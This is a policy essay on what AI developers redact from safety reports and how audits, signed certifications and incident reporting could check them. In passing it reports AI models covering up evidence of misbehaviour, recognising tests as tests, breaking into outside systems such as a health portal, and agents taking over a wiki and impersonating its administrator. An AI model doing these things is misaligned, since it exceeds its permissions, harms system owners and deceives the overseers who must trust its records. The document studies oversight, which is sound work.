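Safety reports can't follow the rule that only immaterial facts may be left out, because the most important facts are often the most dangerous to publish. For example, a list of the requests that got past a filter would be the most useful information both for someone checking whether the filter works and for an attacker.

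### Scores, thresholds, questions and weak points

Publishing a model's total score on a set of biology questions is close to harmless. An attacker might use the score to choose which company's model to try, but could also find that out by trying several. Readers need the score to compare the model with people and with earlier models, so developers should publish it.

Announcing that a model has crossed a danger threshold is a little riskier, because attackers learn that the model may be worth their effort. It is also what the public most needs to know, since governments, hospitals and companies that sell laboratory materials may have to prepare. A developer can deal with much of the risk by switching on stricter safeguards before the announcement, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Officials can use a general statement that a model might help people with basic scientific training, but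 a list of the steps where it helps most would also show attackers how to use it.

Test questions are harder to classify. Questions about weapons can reveal which problems hold attackers back and, with the answers attached, how to solve them. Developers also have a reason to withhold harmless questions, to keep them out of later models' training data. This protects the test rather than the public, so a developer should say which reason applies. STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, calls for a sample question and makes allowance for details too sensitive to print. One or two harmless examples let a reader judge how hard the questions are, and other testers can see the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

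A weak point in a safeguard is the most dangerous of these findings, because someone could exploit it the day the report comes out. Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and publishes later, often after 90 days, which gives the company time to fix it and a reason to hurry.

A delay like this would suit a filter that misses one kind of request, but not a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, or a model that the developer has released for download, since the developer can't update other people's copies. The developer could still publish how often attacks succeeded and how long they took, without describing the method.

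### Ten chemical plants a month

The United States faced this choice over worst-case accidents at chemical plants. Under a 1990 law, roughly 15,000 facilities with large stocks of dangerous chemicals had to send the EPA a risk management plan by June 1999. Each plan included a worst-case estimate of how far a toxic cloud or explosion would reach if the facility's largest tank failed, and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had planned to put the estimates online, where neighbours could use them to press for safer plants, as they could with the Toxics Release Inventory.

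The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist anywhere could sort the list by the number of people at risk. In August 1999 Congress blocked public requests for the worst-case data for a year while the government weighed the danger against the benefit of disclosure. Rules issued in 2000 put paper copies in about 50 federal reading rooms. Anyone with identification could read the estimates for plants near their home or workplace, and for up to ten other plants a month. They could take notes but not photocopies. Officials who needed the data for their work could have it but faced fines for releasing it improperly.

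The limit of ten plants a month was clever because it separated two uses of the same data. Someone worried about a nearby plant could look it up in an afternoon, but one person trying to rank all 15,000 plants would need 1,500 months, or 125 years. The public could still see totals. In 2003, for example, the US General Accounting Office reported that EPA had counted 123 plants where a worst-case release could threaten more than a million people.

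It is hard to say how well this worked, partly because nobody can tell whether the restriction prevented an attack. A 2006 survey by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, found 284 facilities that had switched to safer chemicals or processes since 1999, but some might have done so anyway, and more might have switched if the data had been online. After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA also took the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website, including accident histories.

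A developer can't copy the ten-a-month limit directly, because even a single jailbreak (wording that defeats a safeguard) is dangerous. The limit would make more sense for results that are harmless individually but together form a guide, such as a model's scores on hundreds of laboratory tasks.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed between people. The teams wanted to publish so that health officials could watch for similar changes in wild viruses.

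That December, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government was to find a way to pass those details to scientists and officials who needed them, but nobody managed to set up such a system. It would have required deciding who qualified in dozens of countries and trusting all of them to keep the secret.

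In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because it saw no practical way to share them selectively. The advisory board read revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, after the dispute had kept the details from most scientists for about half a year.

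AI developers have an advantage here, because regulators and outside evaluators already exist to receive the parts that the public shouldn't see. But the flu scientists knew the secret and wanted to publish it, while a developer with a worrying test result usually has less reason to argue for openness.

### Bank examinations and stress tests

Bank supervisors also make findings every year that can be dangerous to publish. In the United States, examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 and list what its managers must fix, and the bank isn't allowed to reveal either. Managers may be franker with examiners who keep their findings private. News that a bank is weak can also lead customers to withdraw their money, which can destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

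The drawback of the secrecy became clear when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved criticisms on file, about three times the number at similar banks. Depositors learned this seven weeks later, from the Fed's review. If the Fed had published the criticisms in 2022, the managers might have acted on them, or the run might have started a year earlier.

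In May 2009 the Fed and other agencies published stress test results estimating how much 19 large banking groups would lose in a deeper recession, and said that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. This didn't set off a run. The banks had six months to raise the money, and the government had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise. Stavros Peristiani and colleagues (2010) found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but learned from how large the shortfalls were.

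Publishing the results of a flawed test can itself do harm. European supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks in stress tests in July 2010, and by late November the Irish government had agreed to an international bailout, largely because of its banks.

The American stress tests suggest that a frightening result is safer to publish once a remedy is ready. The tests also depend on supervisors choosing the scenario and publishing the result. In each of these disputes, the government or an official board helped decide what to withhold. Under California law, the developer alone decides what to withhold from its published safety report.

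### The rules on redaction

SB 53 lets a developer redact the public version of a report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These grounds are reasonable, but the law gives trade secrets the same weight as public safety and doesn't require the developer to weigh either one against the public's need to know. It also doesn't require anyone outside the company to read the unredacted text, although the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. The duty to explain applies only to redactions, so a developer doesn't have to explain why it left an awkward result out of its summary.

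Under the EU Code, developers send the AI Office their Model Report without cuts, unless national security law requires them, and the Office's staff must keep it confidential. Developers that publish a summary may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't tell them to mark what they removed, so the public may learn less about the gaps in a European summary than about those in a Californian report, even though the AI Office has the removed material.

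### What METR found behind the cuts

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk was an early case in which an outsider read both the full and redacted versions and commented on the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses what the cuts covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons applied to them, whether they balanced those reasons fairly against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

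The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR valued this because readers could be confident that the rest of the text was intact. METR agreed that every cut concerned either misuse or commercially sensitive material, and thought that publishing it would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done harm.

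METR also asked Anthropic to summarize two cuts that mattered to its assessment because they concerned how far Claude Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model and how Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. In response, Anthropic disclosed in the final version that METR had seen an estimate of the growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and added some details about Opus 4.1. Anthropic still didn't publish the estimate, but readers knew that METR had relied on it.

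METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic made five cuts. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These are minor complaints, but METR could make them only because it had the full text. The labels also suggest that Anthropic made more of the cuts in this report for commercial reasons than for safety.

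The more interesting gaps were unmarked, because the information had never been in the report. METR said it did not review whether Anthropic should have included everything it had shared in private correspondence, but METR did mention some of that information. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded the model for seeking power, and the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic manual check suggested that those environments were no worse than the rest.

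Anthropic also told METR that its own tests of whether the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. These facts help readers decide how far to trust the report and would not help an attacker.

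Reviewers sometimes have no marked redactions to assess. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the February risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, although the assessment rested substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

### Redactions in METR's own reports

Developers can also remove material from an outside evaluator's report. When a reader asked whether the cuts in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 affected its conclusions, Lucas Sato of METR said they had not. The cuts removed details of a checklist on which OpenAI confirmed certain assumptions, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report.

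METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, opens with a more formal statement that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR acknowledged the limits of this statement. Companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the cuts it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. It did not mention the removal of some details that supported its main claims. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting cuts, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, and tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies.

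Any participant could also have dropped out silently before approving the use of its information. The report covers four companies, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. If companies with bad results tend to leave, the published findings will be too reassuring even if they are all true.

### When most of the evidence is missing

The November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research put more strain on the system. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could cut anything that wasn't already public, and METR states in the published version that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, including that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and it printed a table of the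 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR nevertheless acknowledged that the report didn't make the evidence transparent and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said this would worsen the danger METR was describing.

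The argument is coherent, because if rapid AI progress is the harm, then instructions for faster progress are hazardous information. But withholding information also protected Anthropic's lead over its competitors while the company was preparing to go public, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. The argument is stronger for methods than for measurements. Knowing that a competitor's research has doubled in speed doesn't tell a company how to double its own, although a detailed breakdown of the speedup might show where to look.

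Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest sign that safety doesn't explain everything companies withhold. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

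Brinsa is a commentator working from METR's findings, but his account fits METR's overall verdict, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The private version also said that Anthropic's central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But the public sentence left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Neither fact seems likely to help a competitor or an attacker.

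### Dangerous or merely inconvenient

A developer that can withhold whatever it calls dangerous will be tempted to call merely inconvenient facts dangerous. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential, and they expect non-public information to become more important as models improve. Developers already withhold details of their threat models, which describe how an attack with biological or other weapons might unfold. But Brundage and colleagues also argue that companies could and should publish more than they do, so legitimate secrecy explains only part of what is missing.

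The usual reply is that the public doesn't need to see everything if a trustworthy reviewer does. The reviewer can report that the cuts were justified and didn't change the conclusion, as METR did for the sabotage reports. Anthropic makes this case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it can't publish everything relevant to safety and will instead give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest a redacted version for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

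Outside review of redactions works only if the reviewer can object in public. Under terms announced in October 2026, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms improve on those for the November report, which Anthropic and METR had begun earlier.

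UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the new arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right. Bank inspectors also keep most of what they see confidential, but they answer to a government that can order the bank to change, and the bank didn't choose them.

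A reviewer who sees all the evidence can also be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is young, with no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. A bank examiner who vouches for a hidden loan file applies rules that other examiners know and could apply to the same file. When METR vouches for hidden evidence about AI progress, other researchers may doubt the method as well as the data, and they can't test either.

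Her argument is strongest for evidence that is sensitive only for commercial reasons. For biological weapons, some reliance on private judgment is probably unavoidable, because letting every biologist check a threat model would mean publishing it. Several independent reviewers with full access would reduce the problem, since they could disagree with one another before any of them published.

### What the public still cannot know

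The public has the least assurance about the risks whose details are most dangerous to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, but NDTV reports that SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. It is sensible for Anthropic to control the details in this field, but it doesn't need the same control over whether SecureBio can say it agrees with the chapter's conclusion. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

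The public also can't see what developers have sent to California's emergency office or Europe's AI Office, compare it with what the developers published, or find out whether regulators acted on it. Congress could learn more, and Thezvi suggests that it subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the speed of AI progress.

Regulators could shrink these gaps without releasing anything hazardous. They could publish how many passages each developer withheld and on what grounds, and say whether the unredacted report supports the public conclusion. Developers could also set an end date for each redaction, after which they would have to publish the passage or justify withholding it again. Many trade secrets about training would probably be out of date within a year or two, and a weakness in a filter should stop being secret once the developer has fixed it. Passages that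 describe how to make a weapon would stay withheld because the method remains dangerous.

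## Audits, internal controls, signed statements and incident reports

A regulator who reads an unredacted risk report still has to take the developer's word that the tests took place and the filters were running. Finance and medicine have ways to check such things. Auditors examine a company's accounts and the procedures behind them, executives sign statements and can go to prison if they knowingly sign false ones, and drug companies must report serious injuries to the regulator within days.

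For narrow factual questions, audits, internal controls, signed statements and incident reports look easier to borrow than a common unit of measurement or a randomized trial. An auditor can check whether a filter was on without estimating the odds of a biological attack, balancing the developer's records like a company's books, or recruiting a control group. The case for borrowing these tools is much weaker when the conclusion is that overall risk is low, and even the factual checks require more than this example suggests.

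### What an auditor promises

An audit ends in a signed opinion. Usually the accounting firm issues an unqualified or "clean" opinion, meaning it accepts the accounts in all material respects. If one part of the accounts is wrong, or the firm can't get evidence about it, the firm issues a qualified opinion, meaning it accepts the rest. If the firm rejects the accounts as a whole, it issues an adverse opinion. If it can't get enough evidence to judge them, it issues a disclaimer, formally declining to give an opinion.

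Financial auditors test samples and offer "reasonable assurance", meaning a high degree of confidence but not certainty. They don't judge whether the company is well run, and a company that loses a billion dollars gets a clean opinion if it reports the loss correctly. Accountants call the difference between what auditors promise and what the public expects the "expectation gap". This gap would probably be wider for AI. People who heard that a developer had passed its safety audit would tend to conclude that its models were safe, even if the auditor had confirmed only that the company followed its own procedures.

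Auditors also find little deliberate fraud. In a 2024 study of 1,921 frauds against employers, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43% and outside audits 3%. The comparison is a bit unfair, because many of these frauds were too small to matter to an auditor of the whole company, but it suggests that a developer determined to deceive its auditor would have a good chance of succeeding.

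### Twenty-five payments

An internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes, such as a rule that two managers must approve any payment above $10,000. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed American companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must also give an opinion on them. The auditor first asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. Then she might pick 25 of these payments at random and look for both signatures. She would have a 93% chance of finding at least one missing approval if 10% of payments lacked one (1 − 0.9^25), but only a 22% chance if 1% did.

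A company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error would get past its controls. It must disclose the weakness even if no error has happened. This rule suits frontier AI well, because developers should disclose a broken safeguard before it leads to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's missing biology filters are a good test case for audit sampling. The filters were off for every exchange on the contractors' platforms, so an auditor who sampled even one of those exchanges would have found the problem. An auditor who sampled Anthropic's traffic as a whole would probably have missed it. If contractors accounted for one exchange in a thousand, a sample of 25 would have had about a 2.5% chance of including any of theirs. An auditor who sampled each platform on a list from the company might also have missed it, because Anthropic hadn't thought of these platforms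 as a source of the risk and might have left them off.

A financial auditor can find what an incomplete list leaves out by starting with the totals in the accounts and tracing each large one back to the processes that produced it. A forgotten sales office shows up as money she can't explain. An auditor of filters needs a similar total to start from, such as a count of all the text the company's servers generated, and developers could build one.

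Control tests in finance also assume that the thing being checked, such as a payment, can't act to evade the control. A monitoring system for AI agents has to catch a model that may be trying to avoid detection. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring by having one employee from each organization attack it for three weeks. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR, which had earlier run a similar exercise at Anthropic. Such attacks test a control's design much harder than an accountant normally would. But they don't show whether the monitoring ran every day for the past year, which an accountant would check.

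AI systems may also be able to alter the records that auditors use. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehavior, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as any other critical security system. An auditor who samples logs that an agent could have edited is relying on the agent she is supposed to check.

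### The case for auditing developers

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders using deep access to private information to verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. In the analogy with company audits, a system card corresponds to the financial statements and the safeguards correspond to internal controls. They think publishing more can't replace auditors, partly because many of the details take an expert to interpret.

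Under this proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm even if it never goes on sale. They would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company had picked.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has taken on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level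 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The levels are a sensible answer to the expectation gap, because a reader who sees "passed at level 1" may at least ask what level 1 leaves out. They also make clear that today's audits would not rule out deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues have some evidence that outside scrutiny improves safety. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This supports outside testing more directly than audits, since the institutes were looking for flaws in models, not vouching for a company's report. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for such work. To their credit, Brundage and colleagues devote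 much of the paper to restraining auditors. They warn that auditing could turn into box-ticking and propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one Congress created after Enron.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing so far to an audit opinion on a frontier safety report. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot, and METR has published five reviews since. Each time, it accepted Anthropic's overall rating but objected to part of the basis for it.

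| Date | Subject | Rating METR accepted | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Parts of the reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Tests of the model's behavior may have missed problems |
| May 2026 | AI doing research, February report | Very low | The published evidence didn't establish it |
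| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Methodology |
| November 2026 | AI doing research, August report | Low | Models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

In March, METR worried that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized some tests as tests. METR also noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is fair evidence, but a reviewer deciding before release wouldn't have had it.

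The May review was the most critical. Anthropic's argument that the model couldn't yet replace researchers relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small, with coarse and poorly worded questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people judge AI's effect on their work badly. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered the danger of fully automated research but not of research greatly sped up by AI. This objection looked stronger by November, after METR had reported the speedup at Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a revised version of the February section, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

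An accounting firm in this position would have had to issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. It couldn't have added that the company's unsupported profit figure was probably right. METR could make a similar judgment about risk because it had its own evidence about the model. Its conclusion was useful to the public, but it was METR's own estimate of the risk, not an endorsement of the report.

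The October review was much lighter, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The company made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. The review affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

For the November review, METR drew on a much deeper investigation, in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR agreed with the rating, but its doubt about the early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research matters more, because Anthropic had said that its models had not crossed that threshold.

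We learn little from five acceptances out of five, since large listed companies nearly always get clean audit opinions too. The reservations are more informative, but the ratings don't show them.

### Opinions without a rulebook

If a bank lends money on condition that the borrower's debts stay below three times its annual profit, an auditor can settle whether the borrower has broken the condition, because accounting rules define debt and profit. METR and Anthropic had far more trouble judging whether Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold. METR measured speed by scores on well-defined tests, according to Mother Jones, and a different reasonable measure could have put Anthropic on the other side of the threshold.

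Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing requires meaningful standards to audit against. Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. In her view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Anthropic's monitors, for example, read 0.2% of some internal traffic. An auditor could confirm that percentage but would have no standard for judging whether it was enough.

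Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy what works. Independent scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development, could help set the standards. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company.

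The history of financial auditing partly supports the case for auditing AI developers before standards exist. American auditors signed certificates long before they had a common rulebook, and their practice helped to produce the rules. One of the first attempts to agree on accepted principles came out of letters between the accounting profession and the New York Stock Exchange in the early 1930s. But those auditors at least agreed on what cash was, and they could publish their disagreements. If developers redact the evidence behind each early AI audit, the next auditor can't learn much from it.

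Accountants also have a way to work without agreed criteria. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the firm carries out steps that the client has accepted as suitable, reports what it found and gives no opinion. For a frontier developer, the auditor might report that it sampled 1,000 exchanges from each of 12 platforms and that the filter had checked all of them on 11 platforms and none on the twelfth. Readers would decide what this meant. This would be less satisfying than a verdict of "low risk", but two competent firms would probably produce the same report.

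### Paying the auditor and letting them in

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Late the next year Enron admitted that the accounts Andersen had approved overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was very important to the Houston office that did the work. Congress later barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, although the companies still choose and pay their auditors.

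Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and say new ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. But METR needs access, and Mother Jones notes that companies grant it at their own discretion. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic's new arrangement gives six METR employees office space and internal tools, and that it followed concerns that developers had too much influence over reviews. Better access may make METR's reviews more accurate,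 but METR would also lose more if a company withdrew it.

Consulting may again create conflicts of interest. Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it, and lists Accenture among the evaluators it is working with. Accenture, once Andersen's consulting arm, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on one partner, and so was Andersen, but a large evaluator can still have a conflict of interest if the people doing the work report to managers who need the client.

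At the other extreme, Anthropic asked its own model to review part of the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. A model can read far more than a human reviewer in the same time, so this could be a good way to find errors. But it can't replace an outside reviewer, particularly on whether models like Mythos 5 are misaligned.

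A US-listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor writes to the SEC to say whether it agrees with the company's statement. Legislators could require the same when an outside evaluator stops working with a frontier developer. Such a rule would not require an agreed measure of risk, and it would make it harder for a developer to quietly drop an evaluator that had criticized it.

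### The duties in Illinois and the White House accord

The Illinois law follows the California model, so much of the yearly audit it requires from 2028 will probably compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework. An auditor can do that well, for example by checking whether the company ran a test it promised or whether the designated person approved a release. But the auditor would have no grounds to object that the promises were weak.

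A developer subject to such an audit has a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that the framework made no binding commitments about models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Auditors could reduce this problem by reporting each year which promises the company has removed. The Illinois duty might never take effect. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

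The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covers more companies, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", wording that a company could satisfy with much less than an audit.

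### Whose signature

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a statement with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditors about any significant weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who willfully signs a false certification under a related section of the act faces up to 20 years in prison.

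Signing a financial report makes it hard for executives to claim later that they never read it. Before signing, many ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own departments, which gives bad news more chances to reach the top. But the threat of prosecution has limits. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud at the company, but he denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

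SB 53 does not require an executive to sign a frontier safety report, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Executive certification would transfer easily to AI safety reports if the certified statement were specific. "Between August 1, 2025 and January 31, 2026, biology filters checked all traffic from people outside the company, except as listed below" is either true or false. An Anthropic executive could have signed that statement honestly in February 2026 and been wrong. That would not have been a crime, but a careful executive would have asked for a count before signing, and the count would have revealed the unchecked traffic. "The risk of catastrophe is low" is a poor statement to certify, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the signer privately believed otherwise.

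Anthropic's stock listing indirectly imposes some of these requirements. Its top executives must certify its whole annual report, including its account of the break-ins by the company's models. The formal assessment of internal controls starts with the second annual report, in 2028, but it covers only controls over financial reporting, not safety controls such as a biology filter.

### Injuries after the drug is on sale

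Because trials miss rare side effects, drug regulators keep collecting reports after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected injury to a patient taking its drug must report it to the FDA within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the FDA.

For example, Bayer withdrew the anti-cholesterol drug cerivastatin in August 2001 after the FDA received reports of 31 American deaths from a severe breakdown of muscle. Other drugs in the class occasionally caused the same condition, but Judy Staffa and colleagues at the FDA calculated that cerivastatin had about 3.2 reported deaths per million prescriptions, against 0.2 or fewer for each of its rivals. That difference was large enough to see without a control group.

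The method worked because doctors outside Bayer saw the injuries, there were enough injuries to count, and the FDA could estimate how many people took each drug. Even so, a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir estimated that typically more than 90% of drug reactions go unreported.

AI incidents are harder for outsiders to recognize. A hospital that finds a strange login can't easily tell whether it came from a criminal, a customer's agent or a developer's test. So reports depend mostly on the developer, which has to notice the incident first. Anthropic missed one of its four break-ins when it first searched its records.

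### Eighty-four days

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, which was 84 days after the event.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If that deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it had discovered the incident on August 26 or later. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before discovery, which made up at least half of the delay.

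The deadline probably didn't apply anyway. Goodwin explains that critical safety incidents are mostly events that cause death or injury, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control, along with harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Getting into a health portal doesn't qualify on its own. Even if it did, the report would go to an office in California, and the law doesn't require the developer to tell the organization that runs the portal.

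The FDA's deadline is also 15 days, but it applies much more broadly because a manufacturer must report before the cause is settled. The FDA also requires companies to have written procedures for collecting and reviewing reports of injuries, so a company can't avoid the deadline by not looking for them. SB 53 has a weaker version of this duty. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but they can choose a poor method.

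The EU Code of Practice comes closer to drug regulation. A company that signs it should send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It isn't clear that a breach in Australia would trigger this reporting.

Some reporting delays begin after the company knows about the incident. Moody (2026), on Techdirt, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. In May they began posting under a name that looked identical to an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the story came out in September. Nobody was hurt, so the death and injury tests in SB 53 would not have covered this case either.

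A better rule would require developers to report any unauthorized action by their models against a real outside system, with a copy to the system's owner. Developers could meet a 15-day deadline, since Anthropic published its first three break-ins a week after it started searching for them. Regulators would receive many trivial reports, as the FDA does, but reports of several small break-ins might alert them before a large one. The law could also protect more of the people who notice incidents first. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would not have covered the contractors who used Claude without its biology filters.

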